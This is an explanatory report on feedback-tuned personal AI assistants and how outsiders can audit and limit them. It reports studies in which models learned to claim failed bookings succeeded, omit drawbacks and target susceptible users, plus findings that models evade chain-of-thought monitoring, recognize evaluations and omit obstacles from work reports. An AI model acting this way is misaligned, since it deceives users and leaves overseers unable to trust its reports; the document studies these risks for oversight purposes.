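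Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learner that ignores the future would avoid the problem. In one test, a program played a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. A learner that counted only the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training the programs almost never did.

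The researchers then added a second layer of selection by training many copies of the program at once and, at regular intervals, replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, cooperation now often spread, even though each program still learned only from the current round. One reason is that programs that happened to cooperate started the next round with an advantage, so they scored well and the selection step copied them.

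A company can select assistants like this without thinking of it as training. Suppose it tries 20 versions for a month and keeps those with the best ratings in the final week. Versions that happened to make users rely on them in the first week would tend to be kept, even if each version learned only from immediate reactions. Live trials such as LinkedIn's and Twitter's could have this effect.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple simulation of news recommendation. With the selection step, recommenders became accurate sooner, and the simulated users' interests changed faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the problem may not appear in weak systems. They had built the simulation so that people became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so the evidence is about how much selection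 adds to a change that would have happened anyway.

### A booking agent that hid its failures

The first experiments to test the problem in language models used simulated users too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations, collected feedback on the new version, and repeated the process.

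In one of the four settings, the model had to book something, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the user should take the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. This is close to the example of hiding failures. The conversations were only two steps long.

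In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it were programmed to enjoy it at first and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is feedback shaping in the formal sense, because the message affects the rating through what the user does next. Williams and colleagues concede that it's unrealistic for every user to react this way.

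They therefore tested what would happen if few users rewarded harmful encouragement. In a setting modelled on therapy, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

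A calculation with invented ratings shows why such a small group can matter. Sensible advice gets 0.7 from everyone, while encouragement gets 0.9 from the susceptible 2% and 0.5 from everyone else. If the model encourages everybody, its average rating falls from 0.7 to 0.508. If it encourages only the susceptible users, the average rises to 0.704. Training can therefore favour the targeted behaviour, and a manager looking at the average would barely notice the change.

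A personal assistant would have more information about each user than these models did, because it keeps a memory of them. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could even train a system, intentionally or not, to behave harmfully only towards that user.

The researchers tried to prevent the problem by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

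These results support the part of the argument about immediate rewards better than the part about long horizons. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective.

The study's other main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that their findings matter if even a few real people give similar feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, is partial evidence from a commercial product.

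The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without training it on feedback. It told the model, for example, to steer the user towards an option, keep the conversation going, or make the user more dependent. Given such goals, the model relied more on emotional control, which *CogManip* describes as directly weakening users' autonomy and resistance. A current model can therefore find these tactics without being told which to use, but this doesn't show that ratings would teach it to use them.

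### How people rated real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". This covers conversations that could lead users to believe false things, and conversations in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The most common severe type, the potential to distort a person's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

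The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm were rated thumbs up more often than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it. Conversations in this category were rated far below average. But when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, and most of these people showed no regret. Users seem to have given low ratings when they recognized a harm and high ratings to some conversations where they missed it.

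The study doesn't show that Claude caused the high ratings by changing its users. Someone who already wants to hear that their suspicions are correct may seek out that answer and approve of it without changing their state of mind. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to give ratings may differ from other users.

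The findings about reliance are descriptive. In the most severe cases, people consulted Claude many times about almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching message limits. About a quarter of the moderate and severe cases seemed to involve people with no working support from family, friends or professionals. These people started the conversations themselves, and many already faced serious difficulties. An assistant that started such conversations might find people in trouble sooner, but could also give them more chances to depend on it.

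No experiment described here trained an assistant on real users' ratings over months and measured how those users changed. Williams and colleagues trained their models with simulated users, while Sharma and colleagues studied real users but did not change the model's training. The idea that an assistant might learn to build users' reliance over the long term rests on reasoning and on simulations of simpler recommender systems.

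### Counting only the near future

The easiest remedy is to shorten the horizon. Engineers can do this by setting the discount factor to 0, without modeling the user's beliefs. In the five-period example, the learner then counts only the current rating, so it gains nothing by accepting 0.5 now to get 0.9 later.

The drawback is that the learner also fails to account for good reasons to wait. An assistant tuned this way might start every task that had some chance of pleasing the user today, just as the myopic policy that O'Brien and colleagues describe would send every notification. The company would have to control the volume of the assistant's work by other means, such as a fixed limit.

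A short horizon also doesn't prevent an assistant from hiding failures, since hiding them is rewarded immediately. Selection between programs can also bring the longer horizon back, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' game. In another of their tests, which had no such selection, a common learning method set to ignore the future still cooperated most of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous action, so cooperation often followed earlier cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was.

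Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's preparation would benefit another. For an assistant, this would mean regularly switching each user to a different version. If one version made its users reliant, the high ratings that followed would go to other versions. The technique mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. Users might also dislike an assistant whose habits kept changing.

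### Taking influence on the user out of the score

Another approach keeps the long horizon but gives the assistant no credit for changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for "delicate" parts of the world. These are things that are hard to set a target for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs.

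Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person stands on the short path beside a river. A program trained in the usual way pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Their method instead scores each action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the program takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it can still use the short path.

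For an assistant, the two ways of scoring a course of action would be:

- ordinary score = ratings from the user as the assistant's actions have changed them
- path-specific score = ratings the same actions would get from the user as they would have been under some default behaviour

Suppose the default is plain reporting. A user who hasn't become reliant gives the reliance-building assistant 0.5, as in the first period. The path-specific score uses that user's feedback in every period, so building reliance scores 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, less than the 3.5 for plain reporting.

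The second number is hard to find because, by the third period, no one can observe how this user would have rated the assistant without having become reliant on it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beyond a single step, experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions. Designers therefore need a model of how the user would have developed, and the score's accuracy depends on that model.

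In the same kind of news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had used, the method lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations made the simulated users more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the reward for an effect doesn't prevent the effect, so an assistant that simply handled the bills well could make its user reliant on it without any incentive to do so.

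A penalty like Carroll and colleagues' goes further by discouraging the change itself. But it also discourages harmless changes, because it penalizes any departure from a few approved paths. The path-specific method has a similar problem if designers protect all of a user's beliefs. The assistant would then get no credit for hiding a failure, but it would also get none for an explanation that left the user better informed. Someone would have to decide which kinds of influence should count.

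### Asking other people, or asking later

If users' ratings are easy to influence, a company can pay evaluators to rate the model instead. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the evaluators who will rate it, so it can't target any one evaluator's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on evaluators in general.

Having outside evaluators judge an assistant's work would be expensive and intrusive, because they could have to read the user's mail. They would also need to see the record of the assistant's actions, because an evaluator who saw only the message "Your flight is booked" would be as easy to deceive as the user. An outside evaluator also may not know whether the user wanted the flight.

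Language models can rate more work at a lower cost, but they too miss some harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model then no longer learned to lie about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid helped in some settings, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting.

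Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and supplies a score for training. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Selecting the replies the model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. That is better than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a company relying on such a model would have little protection against the problem.

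Scoring how well an assistant does its tasks wouldn't reliably show whether it went as far on its own as the user preferred. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, the two were only weakly correlated (0.34).

A company could also keep the user as the judge but wait before asking. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes for users instead of momentary satisfaction. Waiting makes hiding failures riskier. In the five-period example, an admitted failure gets 0.3 and a hidden one gets 0.8. If users give 0 once they discover a hidden failure, and discover a share q of them before they rate, then hiding pays less than admitting when:

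0.8 × (1 − q) < 0.3

So users must discover more than 62.5% of the hidden failures. They will discover a wrong hotel date by the day of the trip, but they may never notice a missed refund, however long the company waits.

Late ratings are also scarcer and harder to interpret. A user who feels let down after three months may not know which of several hundred actions was responsible, and people who have quit may not answer. Tuning would also slow down, since engineers would have to wait months for results they could get from a week of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

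Waiting to ask users for feedback may make things worse when an assistant builds reliance. In the five-period example, a company that waited until the fifth period to ask would get 0.9 for the assistant that built reliance and 0.7 for the one that reported plainly. Sharma and colleagues also propose regular check-ins that invite users to reflect on how they use an assistant. These might help someone notice that they had stopped looking at their own bills. But if the assistant wrote the questions and the company tuned it on the answers, the assistant could influence those answers too.

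Some later evidence doesn't depend on the user's judgement. A bank statement shows whether the $300 refund arrived, and an airline's records show whether the booking exists. A company could score the assistant on these facts, which the assistant's reports can't change. But they cover only part of its work, and don't show whether the user wanted to hand over their bills at all.

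## What an outsider can check

A company that scores its assistant using bank statements and airline records is still checking its own work. In an audit, someone other than the system's builders has to determine three separate things: what the system did, why it did it, and what the company tuned it to maximize.

Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports an example from the launch of dots, in which a tester's dot found an article that the tester had written for a publication but never invoiced. The dot drew up the missing invoice and, with the tester's approval, submitted it. An auditor could easily establish what the dot did, because the publication has a copy of the invoice, but it is less clear why the dot chose that task over everything else in the tester's inbox. The invoice also doesn't show whether OpenAI's tuning rewards recovered money, the tester's approval or the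 tester's return the next morning.

### Counting alerts and reading actions

Without the company's help, outsiders can measure what a notification policy does. Researchers could recruit 2,000 volunteers, have their phones record every alert from one app, and mute the app for a random half of them. After a month they would know how many alerts the app sends and how muting changes people's use of it. The phones couldn't record the alerts that the policy held back. LinkedIn logs those decisions, but outsiders would need the company's permission to use the logs.

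The reason for a single alert is harder to find. An engineer with access to the policy could change one of its inputs, such as the badge count, and see whether the decision changes, but the recipient sees only the alert.

More public information exists about what notification systems are tuned to maximize than about what proactive assistants are. Engineers at LinkedIn and Twitter published the targets they trained their notification policies on, but they did so voluntarily, and outsiders can't confirm that later versions kept the same targets.

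An assistant's actions are easier to interpret. An auditor can compare the recipient and text of an email with the user's written instructions. If the user wrote "never cancel a service without asking" and the records contain an unapproved cancellation, the auditor can conclude that the assistant broke the rule without judging the user's tastes.

Counting is less informative for an assistant because its actions vary more in the harm they can do than alerts, which all interrupt the user. One email in a hundred may give a stranger a home address. An auditor also has no list of what the assistant could have done instead. LinkedIn's policy has two options at each step, so an auditor can easily calculate how often it sent a notification. An assistant that reported a saving on broadband one night could have done countless other things, and someone has to decide which of them were real opportunities.

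Unlike a notification policy, an assistant can also explain its actions. But the explanation comes from the same model and may not match what produced the action. Companies try to learn more by monitoring the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This monitoring may be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 Astra model, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

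Changing a fact and repeating the test gives an auditor better evidence of why an assistant acted than asking it does. Suppose the assistant says it proposed cancelling the video service because nobody watches it. The auditor adds a record showing that the daughter watched on Friday, and checks whether the assistant still proposes cancelling. One attempt isn't enough, because the same assistant can act differently on the same inbox. A drop from 6 of 10 runs without the record to 4 of 10 with it could easily be chance, but a drop from 60 of 100 to 40 of 100 is unlikely to be.

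### Testing assistants on simulated weeks

Tests like this need simulated users because a real person can't live through the same week a hundred times. In September 2026, Oh and colleagues described a test that uses them, called Proactivity-Gym. Its ten scenarios each last seven to ten simulated days and cover areas such as travel, shopping, health and research. They contain 124 tasks in total, some of which arise only if the agent took an earlier step.

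In the shopping scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should answer and also notice from the records that Jordan's laptop needs an HDMI cable, which brings the total to £160. On Tuesday morning Jordan has 20 minutes free for a phone session. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, while the warranty can wait up to 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase and put off the warranty. Later the delivery photos show the wrong cable, and the agent should prepare a replacement claim and ask before submitting it.

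Each scenario has three versions with different users, and the right behaviour depends on the user. The "Reviewer" wants to approve the saved shopping plan and the order. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the "Operator" also lets it make the £160 purchase.

Oh and colleagues tested nine language models, each in two or three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions), which made 23 combinations. They ran each combination through every scenario three times with each user, for 2,070 runs in total. The table shows some of the results.

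| Model and harness | Task quality, out of 100 | Did the urgent task and put off the other | Went as far as the user wanted | Trust, as language models rated it, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
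| Gemma 4 31B, Claude Code | 45.3 | 6.1% | 45.9% | 3.32 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, OpenClaw | 22.3 | 0% | 40.1% | 1.54 |

Agents did worst at handling competing tasks. Across all combinations, they chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. An agent that does the urgent task and never mentions the other gets no credit, so a low score can mean that the agent overlooked the second task, not that it had the wrong priorities.

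Even the best agents went as far as the user wanted only about half the time. They often did too little. When the user had delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. Oh and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main tests. Switching it on for GPT-5.6 Sol improved the quality of its work but hardly changed this result.

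The harness made a large difference too. Claude Opus 5 handled competing tasks correctly in 62% of runs with OpenClaw and in 41% with Claude Code. An auditor who tests a model in one harness can't assume that a product built on that model will behave the same way. Neither Muse nor dots was among the 23 combinations.

Fixed rules decide whether a simulated user approves a request, based on the proposed actions, the time, the user's preferences and what has happened so far. A language model only puts the decision into words. This prevents the simulated user from granting permission by accident, but it also makes a persuasive request no more effective than a plain one. An assistant that had learned to win approval by leaving out drawbacks would gain nothing from doing so in this test, so the approval rate wouldn't reveal the habit.

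Simulation is also a poor way to find rare disasters. Suppose an assistant goes through 90 simulated weeks, the number of runs each combination had, without a serious mistake. If the runs are independent, the highest rate of mistakes consistent with that result at the usual 95% level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%

An assistant that made a terrible mistake one week in 31 could still pass the audit. The auditor would need almost 15,000 runs without such a mistake to rule out a rate above one in 5,000.

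### Language models as judges

Most auditors couldn't afford to pay people to read thousands of simulated weeks, so they would probably use language models as judges. Oh and colleagues used two, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and hid which agent was being judged. The judges ranked the 23 combinations and some extra runs almost identically for task quality, but their scores differed. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how complete and usable the work was, Qwen gave an average of 0.18 and Gemini 0.35. A regulator could use judges like these to find out which of two assistants is better, but the choice of judge could determine whether either passed a fixed standard.

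Agreement between judges also doesn't make them right. The two models were asked to rate how much a user would trust each agent, but their ratings seem to reflect task quality instead. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with task quality and only 0.23 with whether the agent had gone as far as the user wanted. In the table, the smallest Qwen model and Claude Opus 5 are about 10 percentage points apart on that second measure, yet their trust ratings are 1.54 and 4.15.

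Participants in the human study reacted more strongly, even though every task in the week-long records they read was done correctly. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, but rose by only 1.27 when it started respecting them again.

The comparison between people and models is indirect because the two groups rated different material. The participants rated a few written stories in which only the agent's respect for instructions varied. The models rated actual runs, in which the quality of the work also varied and could have outweighed everything else in the ratings. Having both groups rate the same records would show how much of the gap is real. The participants were students and professionals who used language models several days a week, so they may not represent the public.

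For an audit, it is safer to count what the agent did than to ask a model how trustworthy the agent seems. The audit should count doing too much and doing too little separately. When the user had required approval, 68% of participants' choices favoured an agent that asked first but left something out over one that completed the work without asking. When the user had delegated the job, only 15% of choices favoured an agent that asked no unnecessary questions but left something out over one that asked them and completed the work. Proactivity-Gym's measure of whether an agent went as far as the user wanted treats both errors alike.

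### What real working days add

Simulated users are only as realistic as their designers make them, and timing is especially hard to get right. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. Software took a screenshot every second and grouped the activity into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI. The benchmark tests whether a model can predict from the preceding activity when a person is about to need help, and with what.

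The recordings show that people use AI in bursts. They ask several questions within a few minutes, then none for hours. Tang and colleagues measure this with a burstiness score:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between uses and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary. A score near 1 means that uses come in tight clusters with long gaps between them. The students scored 0.787, so their gaps had a standard deviation about 8.4 times the average. When the researchers gave a language model the same points in time and let it decide when a user would turn to an AI, the score was 0.166, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the average.

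An audit whose simulated users lacked these bursts could therefore approve an assistant that real people would find badly timed. One suggestion an hour might suit a simulated user whose requests are scattered through the day. A real user could get most of those suggestions while concentrating on something else, and none during the ten minutes when five would have been welcome. Tang and colleagues also found that models trained on the real recordings predicted much better than those trained on synthetic ones.

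Real data also has gaps. The benchmark treats the moments when people turned to an AI as the moments when they needed help, but people who ask a question wouldn't necessarily have wanted an answer before asking. To protect privacy, the volunteers reviewed their own recordings and decided what to keep, and the researchers permanently deleted anything high-risk. That was the right way to treat the volunteers, but it probably removed many of the moments involving bank accounts, medical letters and family messages, where a personal assistant could do the most harm.

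### What OpenAI tests before release

Companies also run tests, and publishing them lets outsiders see at least what the company looked for. In its December announcement, OpenAI said that its system card for dots describes how it tests protections that help dots follow instructions, such as an instruction to draft an email and wait for approval before sending it.

A test like this addresses the first audit question. If a dot waits in every trial, that is good evidence that it waits, but not that the email was worth drafting or that the dot drafted it for the user's benefit. Similar limits apply to some of the tests OpenAI runs on the underlying models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October, includes tests called "Obeying Restrictions", "Respecting Warnings" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". An assistant could obey every restriction and tell no lies,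 yet still write to its user five times a day for no good reason.

To test whether an assistant takes initiative to seek engagement, an outsider could simulate days when nothing needs doing and count how often it makes contact anyway. Proactivity-Gym already includes some tasks where the right choice is to do nothing, because the problem has gone away or someone has solved it, but it would also need to vary how much the simulated user has been using the assistant. If a dot wrote more often to people who had stopped opening ChatGPT, with everything else the same, its messages would serve the same purpose as re-engagement notifications.

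Such tests work only if the assistant behaves the same way outside them. Thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognizing evaluations in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's research, includes a study of why agents behave differently in safety tests and in production. An assistant may easily recognize a staged inbox with one suspicious bill as a test. Replayed real sessions, which OpenAI used to test with its staff's coding work, are harder to recognize, but only the company has them.

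### Logs that the assistant writes

After release, an auditor can look at what the assistant did for real users, starting with the activity log. How useful the log is depends largely on who writes it. When the assistant sends an email, the software around the model can automatically record the time, recipient and text. The model doesn't choose what that record includes, but it can also write a summary in its own words, such as "followed up with the landlord".

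The difference matters because models leave things out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", and thezvi quotes a related result from the card that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. This shows that a company can improve a model in many ways while the model's reports become less complete. The finding concerns the models and not dots specifically, and it doesn't show that user ratings caused the omissions.

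Connected services keep records that the assistant can't edit, so an auditor can check its log against them. Suppose the log for October lists 40 actions, while the user's email provider, bank and calendar together show 46 that came through the assistant's access. The auditor should first read the six actions missing from the log. This check works for messages, payments and bookings, but not for actions that happened only on the assistant's own cloud computer. Engadget reports that users can open that computer at any time to see what a dot is doing, but few people will be watching overnight.

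Engineers can make a log difficult to alter. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later code. An auditor who had kept a copy of the latest code would notice the change. This doesn't help if the software never recorded the action, or if the assistant's description of it was misleading.

An accurate list of actions also leaves out what the assistant noticed and didn't mention. In the $300 television refund example, the assistant took no action, so a log of actions would have no entry for it. A record of what the assistant read could show that it opened the receipt a week before the deadline. That wouldn't prove it recognized the chance for a refund, but it would give the auditor a reason to look further. Read-only research therefore needs logging as much as purchases do.

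### Who has a right to see the records

The company holds most of these records, and an outsider needs permission or a legal right to see them. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, gives vetted researchers a right to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

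The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must help people understand systemic risks, which include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, or assess what the company does about them. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which is Ireland for Meta and LinkedIn. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

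Data requests under the EU's Digital Services Act could show researchers much of what outsiders can't currently see about notifications. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X are designated platforms under the Act. The Commission's rules on these requests, which took effect in October 2025, give the results of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a feature) as an example of data that researchers can request. A researcher studying compulsive use could ask for a platform's experiments on notification volume and see which versions it adopted.

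Assistants fit the Act less well. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request, while a personal assistant works in private for one person. The Act might cover ChatGPT as a search engine, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for its search feature in 2025. But a right to data about a search engine's risks wouldn't clearly cover what a dot does in someone's inbox. Dots also became available in the EU only in December 2026, and Muse isn't available there yet.

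Researchers could still study the traces that assistants leave on designated platforms. If Muse were negotiating with buyers on Facebook in France, its messages would be in both Facebook's data and Muse's log. The buyers' privacy would be at stake as well as the seller's, so a regulator might allow only counts or anonymized samples.

Researchers can also ask volunteers for their data. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. With logs from 1,000 dot users, a research team could compare approval requests across people with similar bills. But volunteers differ from other users, and their logs contain messages from friends and colleagues who didn't volunteer.

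### A workspace that Meta cannot see into

The confidential version of Muse that Meta has promised would make some of this harder. Such systems generally use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while it works, so even the server's owner can't read it.

Keeping private conversations unreadable to Meta protects users, and it could also reduce the danger of engagement tuning, because Meta couldn't train Muse on them. But Meta might still receive signals from outside the workspace, such as how often someone opens the app, whether they approve a purchase and whether a shop pays a fee. Those signals are enough for engagement tuning, so Meta could tune Muse on return visits while nobody outside the workspace could read the messages that brought people back.

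It would also block the legal route to the records, because a company can't hand over data it doesn't have. Users could still choose to share their logs, so volunteers would become more important.

OpenAI faces a similar conflict with business customers. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which lets OpenAI monitor for risky activity even when it discards a customer's data immediately after processing it. Privacy and monitoring are therefore partly compatible, but OpenAI does the monitoring, and an auditor who arrives a month later has no conversations to examine.

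Auditors could run their own checks inside the sealed workspaces. A small program inspected by both Meta and the auditor could count the unrequested messages, approval requests and cancelled permissions for each user, and release only the totals for groups of several thousand users. Confidential computing can help because the processor can issue a signed statement of exactly which software is running. An auditor who had tested one version of Muse could then confirm that users had the same version, which nobody can do with an ordinary notification policy.

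The drawback of counting is that the auditor must decide beforehand what to count. An auditor who counted approval requests wouldn't have learned that Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a buyer. People learned of it because Robb posted screenshots.

### Inferring the target from behaviour

Even a complete record of an assistant's actions doesn't show what the company tuned it to maximize, because very different targets lead to the same behaviour in ordinary situations. An assistant tuned to solve problems and one tuned to bring people back would both tell a user that their internet bill had doubled. To tell the two assistants apart, an auditor has to find situations in which they would behave differently.

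| Situation | Tuned to solve problems | Tuned for return visits |
|---|---|---|
| The user has been away for two weeks and nothing needs attention | Stays silent | Finds a reason to write |
| A subscription rises by $3 | States the old and new price | Hints at something odd, so that the user opens the chat |
| A repair could end a recurring fault for good | Arranges the repair | Reports each new fault |

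Suppose an auditor runs the first situation with 200 simulated users who have been away and 200 who use the assistant every day, and nothing in either group's records needs attention. If the assistant writes to 62 of the first group and 24 of the second, the user's absence is clearly affecting its behaviour. To run this test on a notification policy, an outsider would have to create hundreds of fake accounts and wait weeks for them to develop a history.

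But the result wouldn't prove that the company had tuned for return visits. Somebody might have written an instruction to check on quiet users, like the one in the guidelines for Meta's earlier chatbots. Or the model might have learned to do this from human writing, where people get in touch after not speaking for a while. The opposite result would be inconclusive too, since a company might have begun tuning for retention so recently that the effects were still small.

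A regulator who wants assistants to leave absent users alone can use the test to check whether they do, without knowing the cause. What a company selects new versions for matters more when predicting how the next one will behave. Two assistants might behave identically in December, but if one company selects new versions by return visits and the other by solved problems, the assistants will probably behave differently by June. An auditor who tests only the current version has to repeat the test after every update, and OpenAI changed the models behind dots within three months of their launch.

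The best evidence of a company's target is which versions it chooses to release. Suppose an auditor obtains the results of a company's last 30 trials and finds eight in which weekly use rose while the share of correctly finished tasks fell. If the company released the new version in seven of those eight, it was selecting for use, whatever aims it states publicly. Twitter's published results allow a small check of this kind. Its engineers rejected the policy that gained the most daily users, which shows that daily users weren't their only target.

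Readable actions help answer this question mostly by letting outsiders test what a company says about itself. If a company says it gives no weight to return visits, an auditor with no access to its trials could still find that its assistant writes more often to people who have drifted away. That wouldn't establish what the target was, but it would justify demanding the trial results. Outsiders can learn less from a notification policy, because a helpful policy and an engagement-tuned one would both often send an alert to someone who has been away.

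## What can be limited in advance

An audit may show that an assistant writes too often to people who now rarely use it, but only after they have received the messages. A limit set in advance can prevent the harm, even if nobody knows what the company optimized the assistant for. For example, a phone set to block alerts after 10 p.m. blocks them whether the notification policy maximizes visits or satisfaction.

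### Caps, quiet hours and the mute switch

Senders set some limits on notifications, such as Twitter's daily cap. Users can add quiet hours, when the phone holds alerts back. Android also makes each app sort its alerts into channels, such as "messages" and "offers", so users can silence one and keep the other. Users can mute an app completely on both Android phones and iPhones.

The phone's operating system, which the sender doesn't own, enforces the mute switch. Even if LinkedIn trained its notification policy on every user it has, it couldn't light up a phone whose owner has muted the app. It could only use another channel, such as email. Senders do keep some influence through the labels they give notifications. An app can file an advertisement under "messages", and an iPhone app can mark an alert as time-sensitive, which lets it through some quiet settings unless the user forbids it.

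### Laws on night-time notifications

Two American states have tried to set quiet hours for children by law. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, includes a rule that would bar services with personalized feeds from sending notifications to users they know to be minors between midnight and 6 a.m., or during school hours on weekdays from September to May, unless a parent consents. A federal judge blocked the rule on free-speech grounds on 31 December 2024, the day before it was due to take effect, partly because it left other apps free to notify the same children at the same hours. The Ninth Circuit appeals court left that order in place when it ruled on other parts of the law in September 2025.

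New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, bans sending minors notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes its rules. She published a draft of them in September 2025.

Both laws draw a bright line. A regulator can show a breach from the time of the alert and the age of the recipient, without judging motives or proving that the alert did any damage.

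These laws would do little to limit assistants. Meta offers Muse only to people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), and a private conversation with an assistant isn't a feed. A curfew on messages also wouldn't limit what an assistant does overnight. The assistant could cancel a subscription at 2 a.m. and wait until 7 a.m. to tell the user.

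A stricter kind of quiet hours would switch off the whole assistant. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a parental control that makes ChatGPT unavailable at times the parent chooses. Adults with a dot have to take more care because pausing it may not stop tasks they scheduled separately or work it has handed to Codex or ChatGPT Work, according to Tom's Guide.

### The limits on dots and Muse

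The firmest limits withhold a tool from the model. While a dot does research the user didn't ask for, the software gives the model no way to send email, so no amount of tuning could enable it to send one. Meta lets users set a similar limit on Muse for each app, for example by allowing it to read their mail but not send any.

Dots have been less flexible. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that a test by the technology site TechCrunch found in October that a dot wouldn't accept read-only access to cloud storage. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, conceded that the company still had to build much finer controls.

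A user of either product can disconnect an app, but this only stops new access. Search Engine Journal found in OpenAI's help pages that a dot keeps what it has already saved from a disconnected app. Users couldn't view or edit single memories, so they could only remove one by resetting the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. Users of Muse can ask it to forget particular things. Permissions also carry over between OpenAI's products, so if someone has already connected a calendar to ChatGPT, their dot may be able to read it on its first day.

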